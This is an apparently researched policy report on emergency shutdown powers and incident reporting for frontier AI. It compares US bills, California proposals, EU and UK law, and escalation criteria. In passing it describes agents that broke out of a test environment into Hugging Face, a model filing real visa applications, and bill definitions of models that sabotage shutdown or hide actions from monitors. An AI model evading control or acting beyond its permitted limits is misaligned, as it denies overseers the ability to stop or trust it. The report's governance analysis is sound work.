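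The agencies worked with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI alignment, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Newsom published their report on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises it. Developers would have to write plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the plans would have to be verified. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

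The governor's summary describes the shutdown power as a general authority to act in an emergency, but Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, wrote that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. On Johnson's account, the state would step in only after the company had failed to act, which makes abuse of the power less likely but slows the response. Legislators will have to choose between the two versions and decide how long an order can last and how a company can appeal.

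California has no emergency shutdown power yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The attorney general sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks in the same week as that article. A lawsuit may punish the company for what its agents did, but it is a slow way to stop a model that is still causing harm.

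### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the text was ready before the scandal that drew attention to it. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the attack.

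The bill would cover AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise both definitions annually. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend a risky account and shut the model down.

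Officials could issue an emergency order once they determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
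- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.

The last item on the list is so broad that, read literally, it covers a customer service chatbot that pursues some harmless purpose nobody gave it. The bill requires orders to be proportionate to the incident, which is the main protection against a shutdown over something trivial.

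The power is narrow in that officials can use it only after an incident has happened. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text of the bill doesn't let officials issue an emergency order because of a risk alone. It mentions a "credible risk" only in a passage about the abilities companies must build. Under that passage, the department would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one capability, suspend the model or shut it down, depending on how severe and immediate the danger is. The company might also move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

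The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

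The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. The higher fine would ruin a company that only just meets the revenue test of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day than the maximum fine.

### The FRONTIER Act

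Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. It grew out of a draft they had published in June. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model.

The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines as a present or impending danger of a catastrophe. As in SB 53, a catastrophe would involve 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to contribute materially to the harm by helping someone with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control. The secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only if the likely harm was on that scale. Lieu's bill has a lower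 threshold, which ten deaths would meet.

Orders would come in two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would expire after 45 days. The developer would first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer had complied or the danger had passed.

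These terms combine regular renewals, as in ESMA's ban, with conditions like those Italy set for OpenAI. A developer could also ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Executives at a large company would find a criminal charge harder to ignore than a fine.

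Section 8 covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so an order could apply to the research model that OpenAI used only internally. The Kill Switch Act could not apply to that model because the Act covers only systems that a company offers to others.

The FRONTIER Act's weakness is how officials would learn of a danger. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess them continuously. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Smaller frontier developers would be subject to the same emergency orders but would have no outside assessor obliged to report such a risk.

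### Where the federal bills stand

Neither bill has passed a committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will chair the House Democratic caucus and his party will control both chambers.

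The FRONTIER Act went to two other committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to work through the text in September and to add rules on containing models. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month. Also on 19 November, three other members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act with its own emergency power, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

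Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, planned an AI kill switch bill in mid-September. Senators did not expect his bill or two rival AI bills to advance, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The Senate blocked Kennedy's attempt to hurry his bill through (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*).

President Trump is another obstacle. Before the midterm elections, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Both House bills have Republican sponsors, which may help, but Trump has called demands for an AI slowdown a "conspiracy".

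The two House bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a Homeland Security order in a serious emergency would probably lead to a dispute over which department had authority. Homeland Security might hear from the victims of an attack sooner, because it contains the agency that helps defend American networks. Commerce would rely on a new AI security office that the FRONTIER Act would create.

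California's plans also depend on the outcome. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. This ban doesn't list state shutdown orders, but it does cover the audits and reports California has proposed, which would supply much of the evidence for an order. Trahan's November summary would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

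### Powers that Europe and Britain already have

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

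Before asking a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It may also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit on a restriction and does not require the Commission to show an emergency. It requires a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk only when the Commission requests mitigation measures, not when it requests withdrawal. Providers can challenge the Commission in the EU courts.

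The Commission is not known to have withdrawn a model. It apparently never used its power under the Digital Services Act to order X to act against Grok's images, which suggests that it would try dialogue first. The power to withdraw models also applies to those on the EU market, so it would do little about a model that its developer was still testing on American servers, as in the Hugging Face case.

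Britain has only a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. The regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. An attack by AI agents on hospitals or the power supply could meet the threshold, but it is high, and ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

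The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended emergency powers designed for AI, and an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed the same kind of powers. The government's original bill, introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct data centres and other regulated companies to act against a threat to national security. Ministers could perhaps use this power on an AI model by directing the data centre that runs it, but the bill was not written for that purpose, and a company could dispute the order. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI that would settle the matter.

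### Who decides, and for how long

| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | UK Civil Contingencies Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission | Ministers, subject to Parliament's approval |
| On what evidence | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | An event threatens serious damage |
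| For how long | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable terms of 90 | No limit stated | 30 days at most, unless ministers make new regulations |
| Court review | Federal appeals court, on petition within 60 days | Hearing with the burden on the secretary, then the federal courts | EU courts | Ordinary judicial review |

The FRONTIER Act gives developers the most protection and requires the most serious danger before officials can act. The Kill Switch Act makes a shutdown easier to start and harder to end. Congress could combine the low threshold of Lieu's bill with the expiry dates and hearing of the FRONTIER Act, so that a wrongful order over a minor incident would last weeks at most.

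### Could officials abuse the power?

A minister who can shut down a company's main product might use the threat of a shutdown to win favours or punish critics. The risk is greatest where an order has no end date. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could leave a shutdown in place while the company argued its case in court, and losing access to customers for several months might do more damage than any fine. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but Congress would have to pass a law to lift an order.

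Lieu has argued that a statute would supply a "clear authority and process". The US government has already restricted frontier models without one, which strengthens his argument. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had used its export control powers to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking ability, as Lieu said in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Congress wrote those powers to control what leaves the country. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a hearing would give companies more protection than they have now.

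It would do so only if officials had to use it. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to ensure this, but it covers only restrictions that rest on imminent catastrophic risk. A government that wanted to avoid the hearing could give national security or foreign access as its reason and return to export controls.

Other countries also have reason to worry, because their hospitals, banks and ministries use American models that an order from Washington would cut off. None of the American proposals gives foreign governments a say, though Lieu's bill would require the company to notify users abroad as far as practicable. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

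The Trump administration also argues that heavy restrictions would make the United States less competitive in AI. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports Lieu's bill, replied that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more work if someone can stop it. That is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but his analogy is not evidence, and customers might equally avoid a product that officials can turn off.

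### Services that depend on a model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of continuity for businesses that rely on a model. Italy's four-week loss of ChatGPT in 2023 briefly disrupted programmers, who had other tools. A company that now relies on one model for customer service or network security could not replace it within hours. A shutdown that disabled a hospital's scheduling or a power company's monitoring might do more harm than the incident that prompted it.

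The best argument for graduated measures is that they let officials disable one capability, such as browsing the internet, instead of having to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything. The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of graduated measures when it writes its rules, but it doesn't require the department to adopt such measures. SB 1047 put the duty to consider infrastructure on the developer, which knows more about its customers.

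Emergency shutdowns will not work without practice. Bureau of AI advises company risk managers to record how long it takes to disable a system and what else stops working, and to test this in drills, as stock exchanges do with trading halts. California's proposal for verified containment plans comes closest to requiring such preparation, but an auditor's review of a plan is less reassuring than a drill in which engineers carry it out.

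### Copies that nobody can switch off

A shutdown order can stop a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not copies that people have downloaded. SB 1047 reflected this limit by covering only versions under the developer's control. Lieu's bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted or similar service, and it directs Homeland Security to consider how a developer releases a model's weights. Shutting down the developer's version might even send customers to the downloaded copies, much as Europe's ban on binary options sent some customers to unlicensed brokers.

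Many of the best downloadable models come from China, beyond the practical reach of an American order. Hugging Face used one to analyse the July attack. A power limited to hosted models would still be useful, because the strongest models run on the servers of a few companies, as did the agents that broke into Hugging Face. As downloadable models improve, the power will cover a smaller share of the danger unless officials can also reach the data centres that run the copies. SB 1047 would have given them a way to do so by placing a duty on companies that rent out computing power, but neither federal bill appears to include that duty.

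### Whether an order could have come in time

Delay would limit any of these powers. Lieu's bill gives Homeland Security 90 days to write its first rules, and the FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days for several of its own. Officials would then still need evidence to act. Ofcom found that an urgent court order required about as much evidence as a full one. A Homeland Security official would have to establish that a listed incident had occurred, largely from the company's own records. Lieu's bill gives the company 15 days to report an incident, while California's experts want the most serious ones reported within 48 hours.

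In the Hugging Face case, the attack ended before anyone outside OpenAI could have known whose models were responsible, so no official could have ordered the right company to act in time. An order issued after 21 July would have required OpenAI to stop tests it had already stopped.

It is also unclear whether either bill would have permitted a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, and the breach began in a test. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". It also fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than the other model involved, a research model that wasn't on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have needed to find an impending danger of mass casualties or $1 billion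 of damage, which would have been hard to argue after a break-in that injured nobody.

An emergency power would have been more useful before and after the attack than during it. In May, when OpenAI first saw its agents communicating in unexpected ways, an official who knew about it could have demanded tighter isolation, although neither bill's threshold would clearly have allowed an order that early. In September, OpenAI itself decided when to pause training. If the danger had been great enough to justify a FRONTIER order, outsiders could have set the conditions for restarting and checked whether the company had met them.

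## Deciding when to act: triggers and incident reporting for AI

OpenAI saw its agents communicating in unexpected ways in May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. Officials can act on a warning like that only if someone tells them and they have already decided which signs call for action. Researchers have proposed several sets of thresholds for AI, and legislators have begun to write reporting duties. Most of this work dates from 2026, so it has had little testing in a real emergency.

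### Eight questions about an incident

The most detailed proposal, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), covers when a government should involve other countries. It narrows 27 possible criteria to eight. Officials work through these in order and reach one of three outcomes. They can escalate the incident, which mobilises other governments; send an alert, which shares information or offers help; or discard the incident, which leaves it to national authorities.

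One proposal for AI incident triggers draws on older warning systems. Under the World Health Organization's rules, officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad and could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these is yes, they must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if nobody has confirmed the cause. Smallpox and three other diseases are always notifiable. The proposal also takes the idea of adding up related incidents from EU financial regulation and the practice of studying near misses from aviation.

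The criteria work as follows:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? Officials record how confident they are and keep doubtful cases while they gather evidence.
2. Does an exclusion apply, for instance for military systems? The proposal has no exclusions.
3. Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop its system? Any yes means immediate escalation.
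4. Does the incident share a root cause with a recent one? If so, officials assess them together. They look back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has the harm in any one category reached the top two of five severity levels? If so, they escalate.
6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading abroad, if containing it needs action in another country or the damage is irreversible. Otherwise officials send an alert.
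7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences abroad? If so, they escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that would have been severe, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? If so, they send an alert.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that maintains its customers' computer networks. The agent deletes the records of a hospital group. The hospitals cancel 400 operations, nobody dies, and engineers restore everything except two days of test results. Nine days earlier, the same agent had wiped part of a bank's archive in the same country. Sixty other customers in twelve countries use it.

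The logs show that the agent gave the command, so an AI system helped cause the incident. A hospital engineer may have given the agent a careless instruction. That possibility lowers officials' confidence, but they continue the assessment.

None of the immediate triggers seems to apply, because the company stops the agent within an hour. But the test, as worded, is whether the company has *confirmed* that it can intervene. Under a literal reading, officials should escalate during that first hour, before the company has checked, so someone has to decide how long to wait.

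The bank's loss falls within the 30-day window, and the paper counts a shared model as a shared technical cause, so officials combine the two incidents. This rule is generous enough that two unrelated faults in a popular model would also count as a pattern if they occurred within 30 days, so officials would have to read the logs to see whether the link was real.

Severity is harder to judge. Level 3 means a significant impact that requires intervention, and level 4 means serious and potentially lasting harm. A delayed cancer operation may do lasting damage that doctors can't detect for months. Officials rate each category of harm separately, so the bank's losses raise the financial total but not the rating for harm to patients. They escalate if they choose level 4, but suppose they choose level 3.

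Both victims are in one country, but some customers abroad have not installed the company's fix. If officials think the harm is still spreading, they ask whether stopping it requires action abroad. It doesn't if the company can disable the agent everywhere from its own servers. Then they ask whether the damage is irreversible. The test results are lost, but the hospitals can repeat most of the tests. Officials escalate if they consider this irreversible, and otherwise they send an alert.

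If the harm has stopped spreading, the lost results have no consequences abroad. But an alert is still warranted, because customers in other countries run the same software and patients might have died if the agent had deleted intensive care records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether to escalate, but under any of these readings they would warn the other countries.

### Real incidents and the limits of the test

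Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Applying them led to escalation for five, alerts for two and no action for three. Grok's sexualised images qualified only when counted together, since few of them would have reached level 4 individually.

The criteria excluded the Tumbler Ridge case on the grounds that ChatGPT gave OpenAI a chance to notice the danger but didn't cause the shooting. If the September reports that ChatGPT coached the shooter are right, the answer to the first question changes. Either way, local police needed a warning much more than other governments did, so criteria for international escalation can't replace a duty to report threats. The paper also excluded a case about military targeting software, which it rated at the highest level of harm, on the grounds that military systems are out of scope, although its second criterion excludes nothing.

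The faults the paper identifies in existing laws matter more than its own thresholds. Laws that require confirmed harm miss incidents such as the theft of a model's weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. Laws that judge each incident alone also miss harms that build up. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal thinking in their conversations with ChatGPT, yet no single event would trigger a report. Officials under time pressure may also struggle to apply legal terms such as "an infringement of fundamental rights".

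Ten incidents are a small sample, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged them differently. It recommends rehearsals with several organisations. It notes that one company can't see whether a rival's model has failed in the same way, so only a central body with data from every company could fully apply the test for patterns.

### Phases borrowed from epidemiology

Officials can also set triggers by the trend in a type of harm instead of the severity of one event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* divides the life of an AI harm into six phases:

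- nobody has recorded a case
- cases are rare
- cases are growing faster than use of the technology, and nothing is containing them
- cases are common and uncontained
- cases are common, but safeguards limit them
- cases are rare because safeguards work

Different measures suit each phase, from early monitoring to compulsory reporting and audits. Health agencies used similar phases during the Covid-19 pandemic, when case counts were too unreliable to guide decisions directly.

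Raw counts of AI incidents mislead because reports arrive late, press attention rises and falls, and the number of people using a system changes. Suppose self-driving cars have 10 crashes over a million miles one year and 20 crashes over four million miles the next. The crash rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5, even though the count has doubled.

The researchers tested their method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database held 75 such incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 press reports. On average, incidents were added 170 days late, and 57 per cent of months had no incidents. The researchers concluded that a statistical model using such data could not determine the phase by itself, and that a panel of experts should declare it with the model's help.

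Deepfakes are harder still to measure, because nobody counts how many are made. The researchers estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a weak substitute because bookmarks show interest rather than use. Phases may help officials decide whether a type of harm needs a reporting law, but the data arrive too late for deciding whether to stop a model immediately.

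### China's four phases

Escalation criteria and epidemiological phases both start from incidents that have happened. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose triggers based on what a model can do, so that authorities can act before it harms anyone. Their proposal builds on the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. That September a standards committee applied the four phases to generative AI in guidelines with four levels of severity.

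The guidelines give companies a sequence to follow, but China's rules mostly concern harmful content and security, not catastrophes. For the first two phases, Zhang and colleagues propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, tests its models for them and commits to particular safeguards if a model has them. Zhang and colleagues suggest suspending access to the model in the third phase, and holding blame-free investigations and regularly rehearsing past incidents in the fourth.

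Anthropic tightened security as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for doing so. This kind of trigger avoids waiting for proof, but Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had reached it.

A developer can also change its own safety policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but eight have not done so. Zhang and colleagues therefore want Chinese regulators to make the policies compulsory and to require tests for catastrophic risks. Regulators would still need tests that a developer can't easily influence. Stock exchanges have such a measure in the S&P 500,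 which they use to decide when to halt trading.

### Who must report what

All of these triggers depend on information held mostly by companies. The table compares five sets of reporting rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is only a bill. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, already applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms.

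| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 in the most urgent cases |
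| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, longer for other harms |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | Developers the Commerce Department designates | Attempts to evade control, thefts of weights, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | The Commerce Department | 7 days, sooner if the danger is imminent |
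| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Major computer incidents | The firm's financial regulator | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 after noticing it |

New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California's 15 days but kept its definition of a reportable incident. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have tied reports to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators replaced that threshold with the definition in California's SB 53, which California officials decided did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Unless New York and Illinois interpret the definition differently, a 72-hour deadline would not have required a report of that breach.

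New York's new office has some room to improve this. It can write rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers there must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

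The EU code covers a wider range of harm and doesn't require certainty about the cause. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a reasonable likelihood that the model was involved is enough. The code also states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Its weakness is that near misses have no reporting channel of their own. If a company mentions one in its reports on a serious incident, the AI Office might not read about it until 60 days after the company has resolved that incident. The office could learn sooner from updates to the company's safety framework or model reports, but the company judges whether a near miss is important enough to prompt an update.

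The federal bill is the only AI proposal in the table that would make near misses reportable in their own right. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced it on 25 June 2026, four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A developer would have to report a model that tried to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one was harmed. A near miss would count only if luck, not the developer's safeguards, had prevented harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified. The May warning is a less clear case, because OpenAI would have had to believe that its agents were undermining human control.

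Moran wanted a separate bill because he thought it would pass faster, PYMNTS reported. That has not happened. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee with no co-sponsors. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rival FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour deadline, and three of its four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

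The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets up a more mature reporting system for financial firms. They classify an incident using numbers they already collect, checking, for example, whether it affected more than 100,000 clients or a tenth of all clients, lasted over 24 hours, reached two member states or cost more than €100,000. They must also add up related incidents over six months. After the first notice, they must file a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one a month later. AI developers could easily copy the staged reports, but they have no equally simple way to count deceptions by a model.

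Most countries have nothing similar for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and 78 confirmed absences of such provisions. Britain and Australia each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on incident reporting.

### The American rules of October 2026

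The White House changed its approach after Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and that within days three federal agencies published guidance on preparing for them.

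The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. This includes incidents that affect no one outside the company, but not those in which an attacker tricked the agent, which are ordinary misuse. Agencies also want reports of near misses. These definitions would cover much of what OpenAI saw in July, but the guidance is voluntary. The White House's demand is stricter, though Hoefer cites no law behind it.

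### What incident databases can show

Public databases are the only broad record of AI failures until such reports accumulate. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used one, the AI Incident Database, to examine whether companies do what regulators expect of them. It started with all 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

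One study compared each AI incident with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's privacy law and a voluntary American risk framework. A program searched the incident reports for evidence, such as words about recalls or shutdowns, and rated the company compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or impossible to judge.

Companies' own monitoring found only 24 of the 480 incidents, and outsiders such as journalists and users discovered the rest. In 77.1 per cent of incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring after release that the AI Act expects. Of the incidents where the act's duty to report serious incidents was relevant, 82.9 per cent showed no sign of a report. Once the harm was known, companies recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5 per cent of cases.

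These figures don't measure how often companies broke the law, because the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems did not apply for nearly all of the period, and a company may have monitored its system without telling a reporter. The study found that 87.5 per cent of incidents that companies detected themselves met the monitoring standard at least partly, compared with 5.3 per cent of other incidents. But the program used how an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so some of that gap comes from the method.

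Mumtaz and colleagues add that the database probably misses failures that companies found and fixed quietly. The figure of 24 therefore reflects what journalists write about as well as what companies notice. Coverage can also lead to more coverage. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud a "default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported the claim as the finding of a study. Databases show which kinds of failure recur, but not how common each kind is.

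### Telling officials before the public

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

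Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency heard from the Americans and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Officials could so start protecting networks before potential attackers knew there was anything to look for. In most of the other incidents, officials first acted after the publicity.

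But officials had this advantage because two companies chose to share what they knew. The New York and Illinois laws would not have required them to, because the weaknesses had injured nobody and no model had deceived its developer. Moran's bill probably would have, because it covers capabilities that could speed up attacks on widely used digital infrastructure. It would have given the companies seven days to report.

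A partial announcement has drawbacks too. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), although the findings reportedly do not break RSA-2048, the encryption standard that online finance relies on. Investors could not tell which systems were at risk.

### Objections to reporting and fixed thresholds

Companies may not report incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer usually sees a danger first and has the least reason to tell anyone. Frank reports are also risky because they show plaintiffs and prosecutors what the company knew and when. Moran's bill would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, though officials could still use it to contain a danger, and victims could still sue with evidence they found elsewhere. This seems fair as long as the protection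 covers the report but not the logs behind it, as it does in the bill. The bill would also fine companies up to $2 million a day for not reporting.

Even an honest company can report only the incidents it notices. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have allowed this delay, and may discourage companies from looking for incidents. Illinois's audits could help by testing whether a company's monitoring works. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August could also help.

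Secrecy is harder to resolve because some reports must stay confidential, as the cryptography findings show, but the public can't judge officials who never say what they received. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates national systems partly on whether the government has published records of how it handled specific incidents. California's anonymised totals would not meet that standard. New York's office will publish annual reports from 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws but requires the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about an imminent danger. Officials could also publish each report once the fault is fixed.

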